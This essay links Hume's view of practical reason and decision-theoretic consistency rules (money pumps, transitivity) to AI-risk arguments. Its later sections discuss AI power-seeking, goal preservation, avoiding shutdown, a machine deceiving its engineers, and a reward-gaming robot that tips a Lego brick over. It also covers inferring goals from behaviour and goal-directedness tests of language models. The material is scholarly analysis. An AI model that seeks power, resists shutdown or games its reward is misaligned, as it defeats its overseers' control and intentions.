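Decision theory is the formal study of how to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes it as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside whether desires are appropriate, so a decision theorist would not call the nephew who poisons his uncle irrational if his preferences are consistent. Hume also refused to call a preference contrary to reason just because it is strange or wicked, so decision theorists often name him as a founder. According to *Humean Rationality*, even historians of economics often trace the standard theory of choice to him.

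In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier equates rationality with satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and requires only that those preferences be coherent and considered. James Dreier wrote in "Rational Preference" (1996) that if Humeans are right about practical rationality, decision theory must play a very large part in their account. Edward McClennen asks in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) whether the practical disadvantages of inconsistency are a good enough reason to be consistent.

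All of them share Hume's view that reason doesn't set our ends. But they also discuss rules that aren't in the *Treatise*, which say that a person's preferences should be consistent and that her choices should satisfy those preferences as well as possible. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and others worked out these rules, mostly in the twentieth century.

### Transitivity and expected utility

Let A ≻ B mean that someone prefers A to B. The best-known consistency rule is transitivity:

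If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.

Another rule, completeness, says that for any two options she either prefers one of them or is indifferent.

The expected-utility rule covers choices with uncertain results. If an action *a* could have *n* different outcomes, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u₁ to uₙ, its expected utility is

EU(a) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

and the rule is to choose an action for which this sum is highest. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to walk to the market for a persimmon. There is a 60 per cent chance that the market has a ripe one. Coming home with it has a utility of 10 for her, a wasted walk −5, and staying at home 0. The expected utility of walking is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4, so she should go. If the chance were only 30 per cent, the sum would be −0.5 and she should stay at home.

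These utilities needn't be amounts of pleasure. Savage and others proved that if a person's preferences obey transitivity, completeness and some further conditions, we can choose numbers so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. We can't do this for someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. The advice to maximise expected utility therefore makes sense only for people who already obey the consistency rules.

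Someone can obey the consistency rules and still break a means-end norm, or the reverse. A woman may rank every fruit consistently and still not get up from her chair for the one she most wants. Someone with circular preferences breaks the consistency rules, but may still promptly take the means to whatever she is pursuing at the time.

### The man who paid to keep the same job

The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes gave an early example in 1955. A university offers Mr S. a choice of three posts. A is a full professorship with a low salary, B is an associate professorship that pays a little more, and C is an assistant professorship that pays a little more than B. When two salaries are close, he prefers the higher rank, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But C pays enough more than A to outweigh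 the difference in rank, so C ≻ A.

Suppose he starts with post A and 100 units of money, and will pay 1 unit to swap any post for one he prefers.

| Offer | Why he accepts | Post he then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | 100 |
| Swap A for C | C ≻ A | C | 99 |
| Swap C for B | B ≻ C | B | 98 |
| Swap B for A | A ≻ B | A | 97 |

Mr S. now has the post he began with and is 3 units poorer, and the head of department can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses the same kind of cycle as an example of preferences that violate expected utility theory.

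*Money-Pump Arguments* explains that to show a rule is a requirement of rationality, one has to describe a situation in which an otherwise rational person who breaks it pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face. The simple pump above doesn't do this. Suppose Mr S. knows which offers are coming and that they will stop as soon as he refuses one. He can see that if he accepts B, he will then pay to swap it for A, which would leave him with A and 97 units. He would rather keep C and 99, so he stops after swapping A for C, having paid 1 unit for a post he prefers. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit people who plan ahead.

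Even if Mr S. doesn't plan ahead and loses his 3 units, it is hard to see what Hume could call unreasonable. Mr S. knows the ranks and salaries, and he can see that he is losing money. Hubin's Arnold also paid to end up where he began, but he at least enjoyed the sauna and the pool, while Mr S. never worked in any of the posts. This makes Mr S. look foolish, but if his mistake is that he gave up A with 100 units, which he admits was better, Hume says at T 416 that preferring an acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason.

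### Sugden on feelings that clash

The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* (2006) that Hume's account of action is complete without any standard of rational choice. He thus disagrees with decision theorists who might say that Hume left a gap for their consistency rules to fill.

"Non-instrumental" in the title means that Hume explains what causes a choice, rather than offering a theory on which choices are rational when they best satisfy the chooser's desires, given her beliefs. He doesn't think that actions can be rational or irrational at all. "Non-propositional" means that a desire, for Hume, is a feeling that pushes us towards something and has no content of the kind that a sentence states.

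Sugden (2021), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, explains why this matters for the consistency rules. If preferring A to B is like holding that A is better than B, then Mr S. holds three opinions that can't all be true, and we can accuse him of something like an error in logic. But if his preferences are feelings, the most we can say is that they clash. Sugden is willing to call such a clash an inconsistency, but doesn't see what it would mean to call it an error.

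Hume's theory also leads us to expect clashes, because he thinks that feelings depend on associations that vary with the situation. Sugden's examples from the *Treatise* include our appetite for a dish, which grows when the table is beautifully set (T 394–395), and our tendency to care more about what we already have than about what we never enjoyed (T 482). We could explain Mr S. similarly, by supposing that he thinks about rank when he compares two posts with similar salaries, and about money when he compares the best paid with the worst paid. Matson and Dold (2021), in *The Behavioral Welfare Economist in Society*, quote Sugden's claim that Hume's account commits him to predicting behaviour that would disconfirm rational choice theory. They also refer readers to *Hume's Framework for a Natural History of the Passions*, by Grüne-Yanoff and McClennen, the second of whom is counted among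 Hume's heirs in decision theory.

One can object to Sugden's argument, as to Millgram's, that Hume's passions do have objects. Sugden can grant this and keep most of his conclusion. Even if Mr S.'s desire for a professorship is about a professorship, having three desires that form a cycle is different from believing three things that can't all be true.

### "In itself preferable"

One passage in Hume's account of why we need government is awkward for Sugden, because it seems to treat some preferences as correct and others as mistakes. Hume says that from a distance we always prefer "whatever is in itself preferable" (T 536), and he calls our later change of mind a "natural infirmity".

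Sugden gives an example of the change of mind. Someone might want £102 tomorrow to make up for not having £100 today. But if she were asked now to choose between £100 on day 365 and a larger sum on day 366, she might accept barely more than £100 to wait the extra day. As the year passes, she will become less patient. *Decision and time from a Humean point of view* gives formal conditions under which Hume's theory predicts that people will stay consistent over time, and others under which it predicts that they won't.

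Sugden accepts Hume's description but can't find anything in Hume's theory of mind that would make the impatient preference an error. The error can't be a false belief, since Hume says that people act against their *known* interest. It can't be a failure to maximise pleasure either, because Hume thinks the pleasures of music and of wine are so different that they have little in common but the name (T 472), and that some desires, such as hunger, don't arise from the thought of pleasure (T 439). We can't treat the calm passions as the correct ones, because they too conflict with each other and vary with the situation. A man may have calm desires both to earn money and to look after his children, and Hume gives no correct way of balancing them.

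Taste looks more promising, because Hume does think judgements of taste can be right or wrong. Sugden imagines someone who normally prefers tea at breakfast, but one morning smells coffee and wants that instead. If we ask what he prefers, "tea" is still the correct answer, since we are asking about his normal desires. That doesn't make it a mistake to want coffee today.

Sugden concludes that Hume had no right to talk about what is "in itself preferable". This is a real weakness in the interpretation, since it sets aside something Hume wrote. But the passage wouldn't help decision theorists much even at face value, because in it Hume favours the greater good over the nearer one and doesn't discuss circular preferences. Mr S. could have the same circular preferences about three posts that all begin in ten years' time.

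### Broome's reluctant mountaineer

Many modern Humeans think desires do have propositional content, so Sugden's argument may not persuade them to give up transitivity. John Broome's "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" has an argument that applies to them too. A moderate Humean thinks people may have any preferences that are consistent with each other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay.

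Maurice seems to have circular preferences. He can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering, because only the second is cowardly. He then has four options and no circle. If everyone may divide up options like this, transitivity will never rule out any preferences. To stop people from doing so whenever it suits them, we have to say that some differences between options aren't good enough to justify a preference. That means using reason to judge people's preferences, which a Humean wanted to avoid.

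A Humean might answer that Maurice's own concerns settle the matter, because he cares about cowardice. That seems right about Maurice, but someone who doesn't want to change his preferences can usually find some difference to care about. Either the rule is very easy to satisfy, or it depends on judgements that Hume says reason can't make.

### Minding the loss

Mr S. presumably doesn't like wasting money, so Hume has something to say to him. Ordinary causal reasoning shows that accepting all the offers will cost him 3 units and get him nothing. His dislike of waste should then spread to the swaps, as Hume says desires and aversions do (T 414). A friend could reasonably tell him to stop trading.

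But this advice to Mr S. depends on what he cares about. A rich man who finds the swaps amusing may think 3 units is a fair price for the entertainment. The advice also doesn't tell Mr S. to make his preferences transitive, since he could keep them and refuse to deal with the head of department, or follow McClennen's suggestion that people can choose a plan and stick to it. And if nobody offers him these swaps, he loses nothing by having these preferences.

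A defender of transitivity can improve the argument by pointing out that the pump could take anything a person would rather keep, such as her free time, and not just money, so almost everybody who cares about anything has some reason to worry. But this still shows only that people with circular preferences risk ending up with less of what they care about. To conclude that they are *irrational*, we would need to add that reason requires people to avoid such losses when they can. Hume doesn't accept that requirement, so he can't use the pump to derive the consistency rules. If the pull of each swap is stronger than Mr S.'s dislike of waste, he will go on paying, and Hume's spectator may call him fickle, but this isn't a failure of his reason.

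### Whether passions settle into a consistent order

The economists Marc-Arthur Diaye and André Lapidus have developed the most detailed alternative to Sugden's reading. In *A Humean Theory of Choice of which Rationality May Be One Consequence* (2005), they agree that Hume doesn't start from consistent preferences, but argue that his psychology can produce them.

They think completeness comes almost automatically. On their reading, something becomes an option for Hume's agents only when it arouses desire or aversion, and the mind's associations link these feelings so that the agents can compare them.

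Transitivity takes longer. Hume describes one passion leading to another "till the whole circle be compleated" (T 283), and Diaye and Lapidus take this to mean that our desires go on changing until further changes make no difference. In Mr S.'s case, this might happen as follows:

1. He compares the posts in pairs, and his preferences go round in a circle.
2. He thinks about all three together and finds that he wants A most.
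3. This general preference affects his view of the pairs, and he stops preferring C to A.
4. Nothing remains to upset the new order, so he ranks the posts A, B, C, and the pump no longer works on him.

Using a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, they prove that preferences which have settled in this way are transitive.

The proof works, but it assumes that preferences settle, and there is little evidence that they do. Hume's circle runs from grief and disappointment to anger, envy, malice and back to grief. He seems to be describing how one bad mood leads to another, not how someone makes up his mind. On the same page he says that the mind can't "fix itself steadily upon one idea for any considerable time", which Sugden cites as evidence that Hume thought our mental states were unstable.

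Sugden (2005), in *Why rationality is not a consequence of Hume's theory of choice*, replied that people are non-rational if they systematically break the consistency rules and the causes of their choices can't credibly serve as reasons for those choices. For example, a handsome tablecloth may well make me choose the fish, but it would be an odd reason for choosing it. Diaye and Lapidus answered in *Why Rationality May Be a Consequence of Hume's Theory of Choice* that, in Hume's terms, Sugden's test amounts to requiring that preferences never need revising. Their account allows for revision and predicts consistency only once the revision is over. This is a fair defence of the model, though it doesn't show that the revision ever ends.

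Even if Mr S.'s preferences do eventually settle, their consistency isn't a norm. Lapidus (2019), in *David Hume and Rationality in Decision-Making*, describes rationality on Hume's view as a possible outcome of how our minds work, not as a set of consistency requirements. If something interrupts Mr S. before his preferences settle, he will go on losing money, but he won't have violated any requirement. Sugden would agree, and would differ only in expecting more people to be like Mr S.

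## What arguments about AI goals assume about means-end rationality

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI often imagine a machine that plans brilliantly in pursuit of something pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If such a machine could be far more intelligent than we are, we can't rely on its intelligence to make it kind.

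### What Bostrom takes from Hume

Bostrom mentions Hume in answering the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine might come to believe that counting sand is a waste of time, and so acquire better motives. Hume thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, so the machine could have the belief and go on counting. Bostrom takes only this claim about motivation from Hume and doesn't attribute a means-end norm to him.

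The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom points out that even if beliefs could motivate, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a highly intelligent agent might lack the relevant beliefs. A machine might even have nothing that corresponds to our beliefs and desires. He repeats the remark about Hume in a note to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), he answers critics in the book by arguing that final goals could be stable and overwhelming.

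Other writers attribute a view about instrumental rationality to Hume. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts Bostrom with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight, and places Bostrom closer to Hume, "who held that instrumental rationality is compatible with any final end". On the sceptical reading, Hume recognised no norm of instrumental rationality for ends to be compatible with. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* is more careful, and describes the orthogonality thesis as analogous to Hume's view of reason and morality but expressed in "normatively thinner" concepts.

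Bostrom uses a thin concept of intelligence, meaning "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids stating the thesis in terms of rationality because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent. Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his pains normally, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom doesn't have to decide whether Parfit was right, because the man could still be extremely good at planning.

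But Bostrom also calls this skill "something like instrumental rationality", a term many philosophers use for compliance with a means-end norm. A person can have the skill and still violate the norm. The woman in the chair has worked out how to get the persimmon, but she violates the norm by staying where she is.

### The sand counter and the drone

Suppose the sand-counting machine correctly calculates that it can't finish its count unless it photographs the beaches from the air. It has a drone and no competing goal, but never launches the drone. Suppose too that it makes sense to say a machine intends things. Whether the machine is irrational then depends on which account of practical reason is right.

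If Hume was an instrumentalist and was right, the engineers can criticise the machine as irrational for leaving the drone on the ground, but not for having the goal of counting sand, even if they find that goal silly. Most people probably picture the machine in these arguments this way, as open to rational criticism only for its choice of means.

If Hume was a sceptic about instrumental rationality and was right, they can't call either the goal or the neglect of the drone irrational. They could use the word only if the machine had a false or badly supported belief, for instance that the drone's battery was flat, though the machine had never checked. Even then, strictly speaking, only the belief would be irrational. They could still call the machine useless, as they could a saw that won't cut, but that wouldn't mean the machine had violated a requirement of reason.

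Korsgaard's view gives a different result because she thinks a means-end norm can't stand alone. A machine that was rational in her full sense couldn't just start with the goal of counting sand and reason from there. It would have to treat counting sand as worthwhile, and so be subject to norms about which goals are worth having. According to Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity for having goals, and that a commitment to morality is therefore part of being an agent at all.

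If Korsgaard is right, full rationality excludes some final goals, so not every level of *rationality* can be combined with every goal. It doesn't follow that *capability* excludes any goals. A machine that fell short of her standard could still predict the tides, deceive its engineers and take over the island's electricity supply. Bostrom allows for this when he says that an agent could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" while lacking some other faculty that rationality proper requires. Korsgaard would object to the phrase, because she thinks no one can comply with the means-end norm alone, but Bostrom could drop it and talk about skill instead. For example, Wallace's man who searches the town for rum at midnight has plenty of skill, whether or not he is rational.

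A critic can threaten the thesis about capability only by showing that skill itself affects what a machine pursues. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals. Bostrom answers that a machine might be highly intelligent and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths fully.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values were never separate. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is plausible about animals, but Bostrom's thesis also covers machines that didn't evolve, and a value-laden mind can still have values that are terrible for everyone else. The objection is more useful against people who expect a machine's goals to be random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*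 criticizes writers for moving from the claim that an intelligent machine *could* have any goal to stronger claims that make hostile AI seem likely. Bostrom's argument supports only the first claim.

### Whether the risk argument needs two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the standard argument for existential risk from AI fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. They set it out like this:

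1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept the first premise only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, and the second only if it means the ability to find means to a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligent machine that can do everything we can, only better, could presumably do that too.

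Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. They say that on the standard picture, this machine could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but not "Some goals are better than others". They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and not the second.

The machine's belief that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning is a claim about cause and effect, and it takes a further, normative claim to conclude that the machine *should* kill everyone. On the sceptical reading of Hume, reason neither supplies this "should" nor ranks goals. On Korsgaard's view, a machine that can recognise the "should" is already subject to norms about its goals. Anyone who grants the machine a "should" about means but none about goals is defending instrumentalism, and needs an argument for it.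 But the case for existential risk doesn't need the "should", only the causal belief and a machine that acts on its beliefs about what would help it win.

Müller and Cannon also argue that a machine has to be able to widen the range of things it considers to be dangerous. A chess program that considers only the board threatens nobody. It becomes a threat when it starts to consider its power supply or its opponent's psychology, and they ask why it would stop there and never consider whether winning at chess matters. They compare a foot soldier, who solves the problem he is given, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general gives up the battle *in order to* win the war, so this is still a choice of means. The comparison doesn't show that someone good at revising plans will also revise the goals those plans serve.

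Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the ability to achieve goals is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But if a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Usually it will keep the goal it has. In one exception he gives, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

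He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the Go machine will rightly reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when neither affects its wins.

Häggström admits that it is a bit circular to assume a stable final goal in order to show that the machine would keep it. He also concedes that "better" might have an objective meaning that would change the machine's goal. This would require that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and admits that most of his reasoning fails if it holds. Hume supports Häggström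 against the third condition, because at T 465 he distinguishes knowing virtue from conforming the will to it and denies that the first guarantees the second. This support doesn't depend on whether Hume held a means-end norm.

Müller and Cannon raise the possibility that a machine might revise its goal and not act on the new one. Häggström replies that this cannot happen, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts towards achieving. By that definition, the machine that leaves its drone on the ground does not have the goal of counting sand. The definition is good for predicting what machines do, but it also means that no machine can neglect its goal, so saying that a machine rationally pursues its goal is no praise. Korsgaard made the same complaint against Hume for inferring people's ends from their conduct. To show that a machine is neglecting the means to its goal, we need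 evidence of the goal other than the behaviour we are judging.

Müller and Cannon's objection works against anyone who says that a fully rational machine could have any goal and assumes without argument that rationality concerns only means. To refute the claim that a highly capable machine could have any goal, they would have to show that the skills that make a machine dangerous also tend to improve its goals. Their evidence is that human beings sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. This shows that such change is possible, but a machine built differently might not change its goals in this way. They also accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

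### What is useful, what machines will do and what they ought to do

Bostrom's companion claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things are useful for almost any final goal, including staying in existence, keeping the same goal, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that things like money and power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI systems will disempower humanity, we would need the still stronger claim that they are likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

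There is also the normative claim that a machine *ought* to seek resources or has reason to. Bostrom often writes about "instrumental reasons", but he says he focuses on instrumental rationality because it is the most relevant concept for predicting what systems would *do*. Stephen Omohundro, who published the idea before Bostrom, called these tendencies "drives". *Instrumental succession* (2026) explains that he meant only a disposition, though some people objected that the word implied desire. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise use convergence to suggest that AI systems *will* seek power and self-preservation.

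Even if Hume was a sceptic about norms of instrumental rationality, he could accept everything except the normative claim. Electricity helps a machine count sand, which is a fact about causes and effects. The claim that the machine will therefore seek electricity is a prediction. Hume makes similar predictions about people when he says that those who desire something come to desire its causes. Whether such predictions hold for a machine depends on how people built and trained it.

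Sharadin treats the thesis as a claim about reasons. On a widely held view, someone has an instrumental reason to do something if it promotes one of their goals. Sharadin argues that if promoting a goal means making it more probable, an action always has to be compared with some alternative. Buying a power station may promote the sand count compared with shutting down, but not compared with buying a better camera. Sharadin concludes that neither this account of promotion nor the main alternative account supports the claim that almost any superintelligent agent has reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

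In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz denies that a murderer can give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. If Raz is right and counting sand is worthless, the machine's goal gives it no reason to buy a power station. But the machine might buy one anyway, just as a nephew who wants his uncle's house might poison his uncle despite having no reason to. Sharadin's question still matters for prediction, because a machine that compares its options may well choose the camera.

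The difference between predicting and requiring also matters for the claim that a machine will protect its goal from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-end rationality doesn't require a machine to do this. The machine can take the means to its goal while it has the goal, and once it has dropped the goal it has no such means to take, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has. This agrees with the wide-scope norm, which people can satisfy by giving up an end. A *planned* change is harder to excuse. If a machine intends to make a million paperclips by Friday, believes that it will fail unless it still has that goal on Thursday, and arranges to delete the goal on Wednesday, it looks incoherent as soon as it makes the arrangement.

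Even if the argument succeeds, Häggström's paperclip maker will usually keep its goal without any norm requiring it to, because it compares its options by how many paperclips they would produce. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even among instrumentally rational agents whose desires are selected at random.

### How much the assumption of rationality predicts

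Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks what we could predict about a machine if we knew that it maximises expected utility but knew nothing about its final goals. He treats having more power as having a larger range of prospects to choose from. Under several precise versions of this idea, a machine with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose more power over less.

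But many options can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A machine can either rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or favour one, which then has a probability of 1/2 while the others have 1/6 each. With four outcomes, Tarsney's example gives these expected utilities:

| Machine | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
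| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased machine would choose the ability to prevent the one bad outcome, and the other would choose the ability to make the one good outcome more likely. We can't tell which ability a machine will choose unless we know something about its goals. Tarsney thinks that we can predict more from convergence when a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would favour pursuing such power unless it meant giving up a great deal or they expected to do very well without it. In a world of many competing powers, we may be able to predict relatively little from convergence.

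Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They showed that in certain models, being shut down leaves an agent with fewer options, and that shutting down isn't the best choice for most ways of shuffling the agent's rewards among the possible states. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not the shuffled ones. If it values being shut down at 3 and nothing else at more than 2, it will shut itself down. The shuffled rewards matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorem doesn't show that it could.

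These results also assume that the machine maximises expected utility. The usual defence is the coherence argument that agents that don't maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, like those of Mr S. in the money pump, so training will tend to eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments, and Thorstad says it may not be obvious that AI systems are well modelled as maximisers. Bostrom himself had doubts in 2012 about the parallel argument for consistent beliefs, that a clever bookmaker can profit from anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. He pointed out that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or refuses to bet, has little to lose from some inconsistency and may save effort by not correcting it.

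We can therefore use coherence arguments to predict behaviour only if we combine them with facts about training. If training repeatedly exposes a system to exploitable choices and penalises its losses, we can expect it to become more consistent *in choices like those*. Hume could accept this, since it concerns only what causes consistent behaviour. An instrumentalist who thinks that reason also requires consistency still needs evidence about what the system will do.

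### Standards a sceptic can still use

People who think that no action is irrational can still criticise an AI system. One of Thorstad's examples is a system that was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of part of the red brick, so it learned to turn that brick on its end and let go. Even an instrumentalist would struggle to call this irrational, because it was an effective way to get the reward.

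One standard is whether the system's beliefs were accurate, which is the only one of these standards that Hume would assign to reason. As far as the example goes, they were. Another is whether the system met its designers' specification. It did what they rewarded but not what they wanted, so the answer depends on which of these "specification" means. Thorstad quotes Joe Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. By that definition, the standard is what the designers wanted.

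The user's instructions are a separate standard, since a user may ask for something the designers forbid. If the nephew asked a system for help with the doses and it refused, it would disobey its user but probably do what its designers wanted.

Human approval is a different standard, because a system could satisfy its designers and its user and still horrify everyone else. It is the closest of these standards to Hume's own account of blame. Thorstad reports that Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Thorstad points out that this definition also covers a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, so anyone using it also has to say how bad the misalignment is.

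## How means-end failure is detected in AI systems

Engineers can't tell from an idle drone alone that the sand-counting machine has neglected the means to its goal. Because of the difficulty Korsgaard raises about inferring ends from conduct, they need separate evidence of the machine's goal and beliefs.

Even when the engineers know the machine's goal, its failure to act may have other explanations. The machine may have a false belief about what the count requires, lack the skill to fly a drone, or have another goal, such as saving its battery. The engineers have found something like instrumental incoherence only if the machine knew the means, could have taken it, still had the goal, and didn't act.

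### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how little we can infer from behaviour alone. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching them. They describe an agent as a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

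A simple formula illustrates the problem. Suppose that each morning the machine either launches the drone (A) or leaves it on the ground (B), and that the probability of a launch is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is how much more the machine values A than B, and b is how reliably it acts on its values. If b is 0, it chooses at random. If b is negative, it tends to choose what it values less. The engineers see it launch the drone on about 90 per cent of mornings.

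| b | d | What the machine is like | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | It prefers launching and acts on its preferences fairly reliably | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.2 | It prefers launching twice as strongly but acts on its preferences half as reliably | 0.90 |
| −2 | −1.1 | It prefers leaving the drone on the ground and usually does the opposite of what it prefers | 0.90 |

The machine acts against its preference one morning in ten if either of the first two rows is right, and nine mornings in ten if the last row is right. Watching for another year won't show which row is right, because it only gives the engineers a more exact figure for b × d, which is 2.2 in every row. Also offering the machine a choice between the drone and a kite would help a little. If it chose the drone 75 per cent of the time, b times the difference in value between the two would be about 1.1, so that difference would be about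 half of d if b hadn't changed. But the engineers still wouldn't know whether the machine preferred the drone or hated it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse hypothesis that a machine reliably acts against its own reward function. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so the perverse hypothesis is about as simple as the sensible one.

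Some of the simplest explanations of an agent's behavior are useless. In one, the agent values nothing and just behaves as it does. In another, it values each action because it takes that action, so it can never go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person's wants and biases would need a longer program than these. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that gives a very short name to any chosen explanation.

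Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because Hume treats someone's wanting a persimmon as a fact about her. The missing premise concerns how wants lead to actions, and it need not contain an "ought". It begins to look like a norm only when an observer calls part of the behaviour a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises "normative assumptions". They infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

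### Ways of narrowing the choice

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving a model of how agents decide by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. It also examines how wrong the model can be before the inferred values become unreliable. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) adds detail by assuming that agents have limited resources for planning and revise their plans as they go, so an inefficient route can still be evidence of a goal.

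A bias can even help an observer who knows about it infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), someone can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

Even with a correct account of how the agent decides, we can't always tell which reward function it has. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), some different reward functions produce the same behaviour however much data we collect. Observing the agent in several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, if the environments differ in the right way, the inferred values carry over to new ones even when we can't identify them completely.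 In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived limits on how well behaviour alone lets us predict an agent in unfamiliar settings.

In most experiments on language models, the text-producing systems behind current AI agents, the experimenters avoid the problem by telling the model its goal. They then look for separate evidence of what it believes and can do. This works only to the extent that the model adopts that goal.

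### Measuring blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked whether models make full use of their skills. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, and it was told that repeated measurements would help.

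They first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was its only job. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as accurately during the larger task, and scored it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

For example, if a model's towers would average 15 cm with random choices and 17.5 cm with full use of its skills, but actually averaged 17 cm, it would score 2/2.5, or 0.8. A clumsy model could still score 1 by making full use of the skills it had.

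The experiment covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their shortfalls were too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level predicted from its skills.

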